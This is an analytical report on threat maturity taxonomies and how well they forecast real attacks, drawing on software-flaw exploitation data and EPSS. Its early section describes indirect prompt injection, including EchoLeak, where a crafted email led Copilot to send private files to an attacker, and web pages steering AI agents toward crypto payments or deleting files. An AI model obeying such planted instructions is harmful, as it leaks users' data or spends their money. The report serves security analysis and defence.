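# How Well Threat Maturity Taxonomies Predict When Misuse Becomes Real

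## What is a threat maturity taxonomy, and how can its accuracy be tested?

A threat maturity taxonomy sorts possible attacks into stages by how far each has moved from idea to real use. Security agencies, software companies and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use these taxonomies to decide which threats to deal with first. The taxonomies differ in their labels and in where they divide the stages, but nearly all of them fit a four-stage scale. At the idea stage, someone has described an attack, but nobody has publicly shown that it works. At the demonstration stage, researchers or testers have publicly shown that it works. First use is the earliest known case of a real attacker using the method against a real target, and routine use is repeated use by several unconnected attackers. The lag is the time between a threat entering one stage and entering the next.

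A stage describes evidence that exists today, but people who look one up usually want to know whether the attack is coming and how long they have. A hospital asks this when it chooses which software flaw to patch this week. An AI company asks it when it sets a capability threshold in its frontier safety framework. The framework is the company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and the threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

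### One threat, from idea to use

Indirect prompt injection is a convenient example because it has developed quickly and in public. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI system that reads the text for a user may obey the attacker instead of the user. The danger is greater when the system is an AI agent, which can also send mail, spend money or run commands.

The security community called indirect prompt injection theoretical for about two years, according to Freestone's *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (2026). That label understated the attack's maturity even then, because researchers had already made it work in controlled settings, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang et al., 2026) points out. EchoLeak, which followed in June 2025, clearly counts as a demonstration. A crafted email, which the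 victim never had to open, led the Copilot assistant to send private files to the attacker. The security blog Hive Security describes EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" prompt injection shown on a production AI system.

Reports from live websites followed in 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March. Google and Forcepoint published evidence within days of each other in late April, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google searched for telltale phrases in an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, had an AI model judge the intent behind each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, search-engine promotion or attempts to steer AI summaries. A few were meant to steal data, and some would have deleted the files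 on a user's machine if they had worked, though most of the people who wrote them seemed to be experimenting. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

By July, the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text that tried to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for this purpose. The threat had passed first use and was moving toward routine use.

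The lag between demonstration and first use depends on which demonstration and which use one counts. It was nine months from EchoLeak to Unit 42's report. It was five months if the malicious pages in the November 2025 archive count as real attacks, which is arguable because so many looked like experiments. It was perhaps two years or more if measured from the laboratory work. Anyone measuring the lag has to make the same choice for every threat in the record.

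### The main schemes

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its September 2025 release introduced a maturity value, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". A technique is rated feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is rated demonstrated if it has proved effective in a red-team exercise (a mock attack by testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. It is rated realized if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. The scale therefore excludes techniques that have been proposed but never shown to work.

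An attack that works somewhere, such as in a laboratory, can be far from working in practice. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, a review for the UK government, found that academic work in the field usually relies on laboratory experiments with unrealistic threat models, which assume knowledge and access that few real attackers would have.

The best-known scheme for ordinary software flaws is the exploit maturity component of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a severity score published by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. *Exploit Maturity*, from Carnegie Mellon University's vulnerability coordination centre, CERT/CC, sets out the three values in version 4.0. A flaw is Unreported when nobody knows of public exploit code, attempted attacks or public tools that make an attack easier. It is Proof-of-Concept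 when public exploit code exists but there are no known attempted attacks or public tools of this kind. It is Attacked when someone has reported attacks, successful or not, or when tools that simplify an attack are available, publicly or privately. A flaw can therefore count as Attacked even if no attack has taken place. Earlier versions had four values (Unproven, Proof-of-Concept, Functional and High) and mainly graded how reliably the exploit code worked.

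American government agencies also use a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, defines three values for the state of exploitation in its SSVC guide. "None" means there is no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept. "Public PoC" means a proof of concept is public or the method of attack is well known. "Active" requires shared, observable and reliable evidence that attackers have used the exploit, supported by credible public reporting.

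*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) has a different purpose, which is to help researchers judge how likely someone is to misuse a given AI system. The letters stand for plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility is whether system X can do harmful thing Y at all, even once, and testers usually check this by trying to make it happen. Performance is how well X does Y, including how reliably, cheaply and easily it does so, and with what advantage over attackers' existing tools. Observed use is whether people do Y with X in the real world, and the evidence comes from company monitoring, journalism and incident databases.

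The performance stage has no close counterpart in the other schemes. One study that belongs in this stage, cited by Goldstein and Sastry, is Kreps and Kriner's experiment, which sent AI-written and human-written letters to 7,132 US state legislators and measured how often their offices replied. The AI-written letters drew replies only a few percent less often. The method would therefore be useful to someone who wanted to fake public opinion, but the result does not show whether anyone has tried.

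A last group of schemes borrows from technology readiness levels, a scale that defence agencies use to track equipment from first principle to working product. The article *AI Security (AISec)* condenses the scale into four levels for threats: idea or concept, prototype and validation, operationally tested, and productised and deployed. Its example of a fully deployed threat is an attack on a facial recognition system that cost a government organisation $77 million. Applying the scale to threats carries over an assumption that rarely holds for them, that an owner wants the technology to reach the top level and pays for each step. Instead, academics publish the prototype, testers try it on a realistic system, and an unrelated criminal decides whether it is worth using.

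| Common stage | MITRE ATLAS | Goldstein and Sastry | CVSS 4.0 | SSVC | *AI Security (AISec)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | no value | risk identification, a preliminary step | Unreported | None | Idea or concept |
| Demonstration | Feasible; Demonstrated | Plausibility; Performance | Proof-of-Concept; Attacked, if only a toolkit exists | Public PoC | Prototype and validation; Operationally tested |
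| First use | Realized | Observed use | Attacked | Active | Productised and deployed |
| Routine use | Realized | Observed use, with frequency as a separate question | Attacked | Active | Productised and deployed |

The fit is rough. For instance, a flaw that is Unreported under CVSS is a defect in real software, so it is more than an idea. But the bottom two rows are almost identical. Every one of these schemes gives the same label to a single incident and to misuse that happens every day. Only Goldstein and Sastry tell the analyst to ask how often the misuse occurs.

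### From evidence to forecast

Most of these definitions describe how strong the current evidence is. CISA writes that its measure "does not predict future exploitation" and that analysts should time-stamp their answers because the state of exploitation keeps changing. CERT/CC's *Exploitation*, which documents the same measure, refers readers who want a prediction to a separate statistical model, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System.

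Other documents are less cautious about implying prediction. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, exploit maturity "measures the likelihood of the vulnerability being attacked", although the inputs are all facts about the present. The same document describes how a flaw may progress from theoretical to a published proof of concept, then to code that works consistently and, in severe cases, to a worm. It says only that each step "may" happen, a qualification that is easy to miss. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the new maturity filter as a way to prioritise "emerging versus mature threats", which suggests that threats develop from one into the other. *AI Security (AISec)* explicitly advises organisations to prepare by anticipating how attackers' capabilities will progress.

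Someone who takes the stages as a forecast is relying on up to four inferences:

- Order: threats pass through the stages in sequence.
- Progression: most threats that reach one stage go on to the next.
- Timing: the lag is regular enough to plan by.
- Warning: no attack arrives without a public demonstration first.

One of these inferences can hold while another fails. If every attack follows a public demonstration but most demonstrations are never followed by an attack, the warning inference holds and the progression inference fails. The definitions don't guarantee any of the four inferences. For example, a technique that investigators first find in a real incident immediately meets the ATLAS definition of realized, and a flaw can count as Attacked under CVSS without ever having had public exploit code.

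Goldstein and Sastry are the most candid about what their stages leave uncertain. A system that can do something harmful once may still be less useful to an attacker than a web search. One that does it well in an experiment may not interest attackers, or may face defences that the experiment left out. Observed use shows what attackers intend, but only for the current system and current attackers. People who ignored one generation of a tool may take up the next. Negative results are also uncertain, because testers who fail to get a behaviour out of a model cannot know whether a better prompt or an added tool would have produced it.

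They concede two further limits on what can be inferred from their framework. First, it is more linear than real life, where testers who discover a misuse often go back and try things they had not thought of, so its stages may not occur in order. Second, it covers only the misuses that someone has thought to ask about. In their example, an AI system with a synthetic voice and radio access breaks into air traffic channels and causes accidents. If nobody asks whether this is possible, nobody will test for it, and the framework will give no warning of the attack. To look beyond present systems, they suggest expert forecasting, but add that its record on AI is mixed.

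### Scoring the alarms

A fair test takes the threats and their stages as they stood on a fixed day, then follows them for a fixed period. Fixing the day guards against hindsight. For example, MITRE's September 2025 release added a technique that plants false content in an AI agent's stored memory, and Microsoft confirmed it in real attacks in February 2026, according to unofficial notes titled *MITRE ATLAS*. A test should use whatever maturity value the technique had in September 2025, so it has to draw on archived copies of the catalogue rather than today's version. The September 2025 release also introduced the maturity field, so no ATLAS value has yet been in place for two years.

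In an invented example, analysts list 200 threats that researchers have publicly demonstrated. Over the next two years, 20 new kinds of attack occur, 12 of which were on the list. If each entry counts as an alarm, 12 of the 200 alarms were right, which gives a precision of 6%. The other 188 were false alarms, at least so far. The list included 12 of the 20 attacks, which gives a recall of 60%, and missed the other eight. The same data can therefore support a sceptic who cites the precision or a worried official who cites the recall.

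Whether 6% is high depends on how often threats that nobody had demonstrated led to attacks. Suppose the analysts had also listed 1,800 bare ideas, and that all eight unannounced attacks came from these.

| Invented example | Used within two years | Not used within two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Idea only | 8 | 1,792 | 1,800 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

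In the table, an idea had a 0.4% chance of being used within two years, and a demonstrated threat had a 6% chance, more than thirteen times as high. Knowing the stage therefore helped predict use, even though 94% of demonstrated threats were not used in that time. The table also shows why plain accuracy is a bad measure here. Predicting that every demonstrated threat would be used and that no bare idea would be is correct in 1,804 cases out of 2,000, or 90%. Predicting that nothing would be used is correct in 99% of cases but misses all 20 attacks.

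The 1,800 is the least reliable number in this calculation because a list of ideas has no natural length. An analyst could easily double the list and so halve the rate for undemonstrated threats. Software flaws are easier to count because public catalogues give each one a number, so researchers have been able to measure exploitation rates directly.

Forecasts given as probabilities need a different measure, usually the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an attack that came counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. Lower scores are better. For the 200 demonstrated threats, a forecaster who gave each one 100% would score 0.94. A well-informed forecaster who gave each one 6% would score 0.056, and a dismissive one who gave each one 0% would score 0.060. Because those last two scores are so close, a good Brier score is weak evidence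 of insight when events are rare.

Precision tests the progression inference and recall tests the warning inference, and the two calculations need different samples. To calculate precision, researchers start with a list of demonstrations and check which were followed by attacks. To calculate recall, they have to start with a list of attacks and check which were preceded by demonstrations, because even a complete catalogue of demonstrations would omit attacks that were never demonstrated beforehand.

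Testing the other two inferences, order and timing, requires dates. To test order, researchers can check whether each threat that attackers have used was publicly demonstrated first. Attackers may have used some threats before any public demonstration, and the obvious candidates are zero-days, software flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. To test timing, researchers need the full distribution of lags between demonstration and use, not only the average. If half of all threats had a lag of three months and the other half five years, the average would be about two and a half years, but no threat would have a lag close to that.

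Analysts also have to define beforehand what counts as the same threat. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, American analysts feared the Soviets would break into US networks if encryption source code became public. The break-ins did not follow, but criminals used encryption to hide their activity from the police. Under a narrow definition, the prediction was a false alarm about the Soviets and a miss about criminals, while under a broad one, "misuse of public encryption", it was a hit. An analyst who chooses the definition after the event can pick whichever result they prefer, so the prediction needs to specify the application and the actor from the start.

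### "Not yet" and "never"

Attackers may never use some of the 188 unused threats in the example, and may start using others in the third year. If they used 20 more over the following three years, the share of correct alarms would rise from 6% to 16% without any change in the threats or the scheme. Any such percentage should therefore be reported with its time limit. For example, a scorer who stopped counting in August 2025 would have wrongly recorded EchoLeak, a case of indirect prompt injection, as a false alarm.

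Threats that have not yet been used also distort estimates of the lag. After two years of watching, the 12 threats that have been used necessarily have lags of under two years. Averaging only those 12 would make the lag look too short, because it leaves out slower threats that have not been used yet. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they handle it by counting each case for as long as it was watched. The same method gives 12 uses in a little under 400 threat-years, or about three a year for every hundred threats under watch. This rate covers only the period watched. Saying that a threat will never be used is defensible only once the opportunity has gone, for instance because nobody runs the vulnerable software any more.

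### First use or routine use

Measured accuracy also depends on whether a threat counts as real at first use or only at routine use. If only three of the 12 threats in the example went on to routine use, the share of correct alarms would be 6% by the first standard and 1.5% by the second. A real case arose in spring 2026, when Google concluded that attackers had not yet used the published research at scale. Freestone, writing a week later about the same findings together with Forcepoint's, said that attackers were now carrying out the attack against production systems. Khodayari and colleagues, also in April, called the attack's prevalence and real-world impact unclear. These statements are compatible, because first use had very probably happened but routine use had not.

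The right line depends on the harm. A new type of fraudulent email hardly matters until it is sent in large numbers, such as a thousand a day. With a weapon that could kill thousands of people, defenders are trying to prevent the first use, so waiting for routine use would be absurd. The stages don't help in choosing the line. According to a summary of the framework by CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Goldstein works, they describe only how likely a misuse is and don't cover its severity, which is left to other research. The scores above also give a nuisance and a catastrophe equal weight.

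### What secrecy does to the record

The schemes depend on what people have reported, and attackers do not report their own attacks. Suppose attackers begin to use a method in January, researchers independently demonstrate it in April, and investigators uncover the attacks in September. The record will show a lag of five months between demonstration and first use, although attackers actually used the method three months before the demonstration. If *d* is the date of the demonstration, *u* the true date of first use and *h* the time the use stays hidden, the true lag is *u* − *d* and the recorded lag is *u* + *h* − *d*. Secrecy therefore makes lags look longer than they are, and when *h* exceeds *d* − *u*, use that came before the demonstration appears to have come after it.

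Undetected attacks can make the measured scores too high or too low. Suppose the invented example also included ten attacks that nobody detected. If all ten used methods from the list of demonstrated threats, the true precision would be 11% and the true recall 73%. If all ten used methods that nobody had demonstrated, precision would stay at 6% and recall would drop to 40%. A larger database does not correct this error unless the undetected attacks resemble the known ones. Goldstein and Sastry expect many misuses of AI to go undetected, and warn of bias if those differ systematically from the rest.

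The rules for assigning values when evidence is missing or withheld also distort the data. In the first version of the SSVC measure, CERT/CC classified a flaw as proof of concept when someone attested to exploitation but would not share the evidence, or when there was widespread hearsay of exploitation. The current version drops both conditions, but under either version, a flaw that attackers are quietly exploiting stays below "active" until somebody shares what they know. Different schemes treat missing information in opposite ways. CVSS scores a blank the same as Attacked because it assumes the worst, while CERT/CC's guidance assigns "none" when an adequate search finds no exploit code. CISA doesn't allow "unknown" and instead enters the most reasonable assumption based on past events. Each rule may be sensible for deciding what to patch, but a researcher who treats all these values as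 observations will be scoring some guesses as well.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

Some of the 188 unused threats in the example may have gone unused because the demonstration prompted defenders to act. If defenders closed off 60 of the 200 threats in time, and attackers would otherwise have used 28 of those, then 40 of the 200 alarms (20%) were correct: the 12 threats that attackers used and the 28 that defenders stopped. The recorded rate is only 6% because it counts prevented attacks as false alarms, so a warning that leads defenders to prevent an attack lowers the taxonomy's measured accuracy.

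Defences make a forecast's accuracy hard to test, because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without them. Comparing threats that defenders acted on with threats they ignored doesn't fully solve the problem, because defenders tend to act on the threats that worry them most, so the two groups differ from the start. Counting attempts as well as successes helps more. Google expects injection attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, but it is also hardening its own models against them. If little damage follows, that could mean the forecast was wrong or that the hardening worked. Scanning the web again would help to tell these apart, since malicious instructions stay visible on a page even when every AI system that reads them ignores them. Attempts are still an imperfect measure, because attackers will stop using a method once they learn that it fails, and it is then hard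 to tell whether the threat was ever serious.

Demonstrating a threat can also lead people to use it. FIRST observes that easy-to-use public exploit code enlarges the pool of potential attackers to include unskilled ones. Where that happens, demonstrated threats will be used more often partly because someone demonstrated them, so a high score for the demonstration stage partly reflects the harm done by publishing.

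## How often does a demonstrated software flaw become an attack?

Software flaws are the only kind of threat with enough dated cases for these calculations. Attackers don't exploit most known flaws, including many with public exploit code. But when they do exploit a new flaw, they often have a working attack before anyone demonstrates one publicly, and in those cases the demonstration stage gives no warning.

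### How flaws and attacks enter the record

A flaw enters the record when it receives an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that MITRE launched in 1999. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds details such as the affected products and a severity score. The date of the CVE entry only roughly indicates when outsiders could have learned of the flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws whose fixes were public on the code-sharing site GitHub. For 97.1% of them, developers had committed the fix before the CVE entry appeared, by a median of 18 days. An attacker who compared the old and new code in that time could have identified the flaw.

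Exploit code becomes public mainly through GitHub, an archive called Exploit-DB, and Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks for testers. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) found code from at least one of these sources for 24,133 of the 192,035 flaws catalogued by the end of 2022, or about one in eight.

Attacks are harder to record. CISA started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list in November 2021. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) explains that a flaw usually needs credible evidence of exploitation to be listed, and that US federal civilian agencies must then fix it by a set date. VulnCheck, a private company, keeps a broader list of 4,599 flaws. Other evidence comes from network sensors, which log traffic that matches a known exploit, and from firms that investigate break-ins. One such firm, Google-owned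 Mandiant, drew on more than 500,000 hours of investigations for *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

All of these records have gaps. A KEV entry is dated the day CISA listed the flaw, which may be long after attackers started using it. *Ties at the Top* (2026) also warns that attackers may have used a flaw even if it is not on the list.

### What share of flaws do attackers use?

Jacobs and colleagues gathered 6.4 million sensor observations from July 2016 to December 2022, covering 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of the catalogue. They counted any recorded attempt as exploitation, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. A flaw would therefore be among the 6.4% if a bot tried a ten-year-old exploit for it on every address the bot could reach.

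Google's figure for 2026 is much lower. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

The first figure is about 28 times the second, and most of the gap probably comes from differences in what was counted. The 2026 flaws had been public for at most eight months, while some in the sensor data had been public for two decades. Also, Google's researchers counted exploitation they had observed in the wild, which is probably a stricter test than a matching pattern in network traffic. Monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, so the exploited share can fall even while the number of exploited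 flaws rises.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it used a fixed period of 90 days after publication. In that time, there was evidence of exploitation for 0.6% of flaws in Chinese products and about twice that share at large non-Chinese firms. A reasonable starting estimate for a newly published flaw is therefore around 1% or below. The 6.4% figure is closer to the share of flaws that attackers ever try to exploit.

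### What does public exploit code add?

Jacobs and colleagues tested several simple rules for predicting attacks. They applied each rule to the catalogue as it stood on 1 December 2022, then checked the next 30 days of sensor data, which showed attempts against almost 8,000 flaws, about 4% of the total. Among flaws with a Metasploit module, the share was 60.5%. Their figures imply a rate of about 3.5% for all other flaws, so a flaw with a module was roughly 17 times as likely to be attacked that month.

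The module is only part of the reason these flaws are attacked more often. People tend to write modules for widely used products, which attackers favour anyway, and some modules appear after attacks have begun. A module is also a much stronger demonstration than the typical GitHub upload, which may only crash the program or not work at all.

The same paper's totals imply that attackers tried at most 51% of the flaws that had public code of any quality. They tried 12,243 flaws in six and a half years, and 24,133 flaws had public code, so the share would reach 51% only if every flaw they tried had public code. The true share must be lower, because many attacks use code that nobody publishes, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* points out. The attack count leaves out attacks before July 2016 and attacks that the sensors missed, but there would have to be a great many of those for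 most demonstrated flaws to have reached first use.

Public exploit code for a software flaw tends to appear either very soon after the flaw is published or much later. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, followed 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them. About 4.1% of flaws had an exploit within a year of publication. Among flaws with an exploit, the median wait was two days and the mean was 91 days. Since half of the exploits took two days or less, the slower half must have taken about six months on average. Two weeks without a public exploit is reassuring, but some flaws get their first one long after most defenders have stopped watching for it.

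### How EPSS turns evidence into a probability

CERT/CC refers readers who want a forecast to a statistical model called the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). FIRST publishes an EPSS score for every flaw in the catalogue each day. The score is the estimated probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw within the next 30 days.

To build the third version of EPSS, Jacobs and colleagues first marked, for every flaw and every day, whether any sensor had logged an attempt to exploit it. They then described each flaw with 1,477 variables, including its age, its vendor, the type of weakness, phrases in its description, mentions on Twitter, presence on the KEV list, and code on Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit. Finally, they fitted gradient-boosted decision trees to a year of this data. Each tree sorts flaws through yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier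 trees' error. The trees' outputs are added together to give a probability. EPSS therefore uses much of the same evidence as the maturity stages, but it weights each piece by how often attacks have followed it.

The table compares the model with simpler rules on the December 2022 data. Each flagged flaw counts as an alarm, and any attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days counts as an attack.

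| Rule | Share of catalogue flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS severity of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| On the KEV list | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Has a Metasploit module | 1.0% | 60.5% | 14.9% |
| EPSS score of 36% or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Severity barely helps to predict attacks, since its 6.5% precision is only slightly above the 4% that a random pick would achieve. The stage labels have much better precision, but each covers so few flaws that it misses most of the flaws that were attacked. The KEV list had 866 entries at the time, so its recall could not have exceeded about 11% even if attackers had tried every one of them. Only about half of the listed flaws drew a recorded attempt that month, although all of them had reached first use by CISA's standard of evidence. A flaw that has reached first use is therefore not necessarily under attack at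 any given time, or at least not where these sensors could detect it.

The Brier score allows a fairer comparison, because a label can be turned into a probability. A forecaster who gives every KEV flaw a 53.2% chance of attack and every other flaw about 3.8%, the actual rate for that group, scores roughly 0.038. Doing the same with Metasploit modules gives 0.036. Giving every flaw the same 4% chance scores 0.039, and EPSS scored 0.016. Compared with that uniform 4% forecast, either label reduces the error by less than a tenth, even with its probabilities set in hindsight, while EPSS reduces it by more than half.

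Much of the gain comes from using more evidence. The first version of EPSS used only 16 variables, none of which changed after the flaw became public. On the same test, it had 43% precision and 31.1% recall.

In one respect, the test makes EPSS look better than it is. The flaws that attackers tried in December 2022 made up nearly two-thirds of all those they had tried since the middle of 2016. Many must have been old flaws under almost constant attack, and the model had been trained on sensor data about the same catalogue of flaws up to the end of October. Predicting that attackers will keep trying the same flaws is useful for scheduling patches, but it is much easier than predicting when they will start, which is what people usually want from a maturity stage.

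Later evidence on new attacks is less favourable to EPSS. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) used the European Union's vulnerability database and found that 42% of the flaws that attackers exploited within a day of publication had EPSS scores below 10%. Flaws with higher scores tended to take slightly longer to come under attack. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026) is more favourable, reporting a median score of 73% for flaws that the database lists as actively exploited. But EPSS scores change daily as new evidence arrives, so a flaw already under attack may have a high score only because of that attack. To test whether high scores precede attacks, researchers would need the scores from the day before each first attack. Outsiders can download past scores for any day, although FIRST does not release the underlying data or the model, according to *Conflicting Scores,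 Confusing Signals* (2025).

### When the attack comes first

In *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026), Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Zero-days are a tiny share of all catalogued flaws but a large share of the new flaws that attackers use. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises an earlier count by Charrier and Weiner, in which 97 of the 138 flaws disclosed and exploited in 2023 (70%) were zero-days. Google's later study put the number of exploited flaws in 2025 at 127. If that number includes all 90 zero-days, their share was 71%.

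Some zero-day attacks follow a public demonstration, because researchers sometimes publish exploit code before a patch exists. Attackers can also study a new patch and strike before anyone has published code. Google doesn't count those attacks as zero-days, even though they skip the demonstration stage. Using the zero-day share to estimate how often attackers skip that stage therefore introduces two errors that pull in opposite directions, so 70% is reasonable, but only as a first estimate.

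The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least four separately tracked groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the company released a patch in April 2025, and another six used it afterwards. If those four groups were unconnected, the flaw was already in routine use when any scheme based on public evidence would still have ranked it at the bottom of the scale or not at all.

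Public exploit code usually appears eventually. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) found public exploits for at least 651 of the 1,186 KEV-listed flaws disclosed since 2019, counting only exploits written in Python. Among the more severe KEV flaws with public code, the code appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure, when many attacks are already well under way. A study that checked whether each exploited flaw had a public demonstration, but not when it appeared, would therefore count some demonstrations as warnings even though they came after the attacks began.

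Disclosure is a much better guide to how widely attackers will use a flaw than to when they will first use it. Bilge and Dumitras, in an older study that *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* also summarises, searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. These hidden attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest went on for 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times. For these flaws, disclosure came too late to warn the first victims but just before attacks became widespread. The stages are therefore still useful to an ordinary company, which is more likely to face the later attacks than the first one.

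### How much has the lag shrunk?

Mandiant reports that the mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Mandiant counts from the day the vendor releases a patch, so a negative number means exploitation came before the patch on average.

The mean can be −7 days even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit three flaws ten days after their patches and a fourth 58 days before, the mean is −7 days, although defenders had time to patch three of the four. A few zero-days that stayed hidden for months can change the mean a lot, and so can better detection of old ones.

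Other studies start and stop the clock at different events, which is why published figures for the "time to exploit" disagree so badly.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | Exploitation | Mean of 63 days in 2018, estimated −7 days in 2025 |
| *Certifying Ghosts*, European data | Publication of the flaw | Recorded exploitation | Median near 550 days for 2019–2021 flaws, 3 to 11 days for 2024–2026 flaws |
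| *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* | CVE publication | First public evidence of exploitation | Median on the day of publication at one group of large firms, 175 days in a comparison group |

The fall from 550 days to less than two weeks is almost certainly exaggerated. Of the records behind it, 99.8% also appear on the KEV list, which did not exist before November 2021. If the dates record when a flaw was listed rather than when it was first attacked, a flaw published in January 2020 and attacked the next day would show a lag of at least 22 months. The data also stop on 1 July 2026, so the slow cases from recent years are still missing.

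The last row avoids some of these problems because it compares two groups of companies. The first group is firms in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations an AI model for finding flaws in their software. More than half of the exploited flaws at these firms were already under attack on the day of publication, versus a quarter in the comparison group. A lag measured on one vendor's products can therefore be badly wrong for another's, even in the same year.

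Still, there is good evidence that attackers have sped up. Markovic reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to about 18. Zero-days rose too, from an average of eight a month to 11, but Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to flaws that already had a patch. They suggest that attackers may be using AI tools to analyse patches, announcements and published exploit code. Google has also caught attackers with a zero-day exploit built with AI (HotHardware, *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*). The security company Rapid7 (2026) saw a similar rise in 2025, when its count of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation went from 71 to 146.

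The stages can follow each other within days. In one 2026 case, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of disclosure, Google saw one group exploiting it, and within seven days five more were doing so. The flaw went from disclosure to near-routine use in a week, which is less time than many organisations take to schedule a patch. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which the typical company fixed about 15% of its open flaws in a month.

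For new flaws, a public demonstration is a poor guide to when attacks will begin. The lag between the two varies with the vendor and the year, and it is often negative, meaning that attacks came first. An organisation that waits for public exploit code before patching internet-facing software is relying on a delay that in many cases no longer exists.

### What the flaw record cannot show about rare, costly attacks

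The sensors behind EPSS sit mostly at the public edge of company networks and detect only attacks that someone has written a signature for. Jacobs and colleagues say they are less suited to detecting attacks on industrial control systems, vehicles and medical devices. Attacks on these systems could be among the most physically harmful. The count also doesn't measure damage. A flaw that let attackers shut down a hospital counts the same among the 12,243 as one that drew only failed probes.

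Software attacks are also unusually easy to repeat. Once someone has written an exploit, anyone can copy it with almost no effort and try it on a million machines, and a failed attempt rarely has consequences for the attacker. These conditions produce thousands of recorded attacks and make public exploit code valuable. When each attempt requires months of work and scarce materials and carries a serious risk of arrest, a public demonstration removes only one of several obstacles. The seventeenfold difference for Metasploit modules therefore should not be applied to such attacks.

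Zero-days are the closest this data comes to attacks that are expensive to mount. Historically, only the best-resourced groups had them, and Charrier and colleagues attribute just nine of the 90 in 2025 to financially motivated criminals. Commercial surveillance companies and state espionage groups were the leading users among the cases they could attribute. These attackers pay for secrecy, choose their targets, and by definition act before there is a patch. Public demonstrations therefore give the least warning of attacks that use the most expensive flaws. The same may be true of other expensive attacks, but this sample can't establish that, because quietly stealing data is a very different aim from causing mass harm.

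Software flaws are also narrower than the entries in most threat taxonomies, because each flaw is a particular mistake in a particular product. Most of the zero-day attacks of 2025 exploited flaws that had not been demonstrated beforehand, but nearly all of them used methods that had been public for decades, such as command injection and memory corruption. A catalogue of methods such as ATLAS should therefore miss far fewer attacks than the zero-day figures suggest, though it will be much less useful for predicting where or when they will happen.

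For rare attacks, there is also too little data to calculate a rate. Suppose researchers have demonstrated 30 ways to cause a catastrophe, and after ten years nobody has used any of them. If each had a 5% chance of being used in that decade, independently of the others, all 30 would go unused about one time in five. Even if each had a 10% chance, all 30 would go unused about one time in 25. Ten years without an attack is therefore too short a record to tell a threat that will never come from one with a 5% chance of coming each decade, and that difference matters when the threat is a catastrophe.

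## Which predicted cyber threats came early, late or not at all?

Nobody keeps a dated catalogue of attack methods like the one for software flaws, so the evidence on methods has to come from case histories. Six well-known threats from before generative AI had very different outcomes. One arrived less than six months after the paper that worked it out in full. Criminals took about ten years to start using another, and several more to turn it into a business. Two have led to no publicly known attacks. Money and motive explain more of the difference than technical difficulty does.

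### Very fast worms

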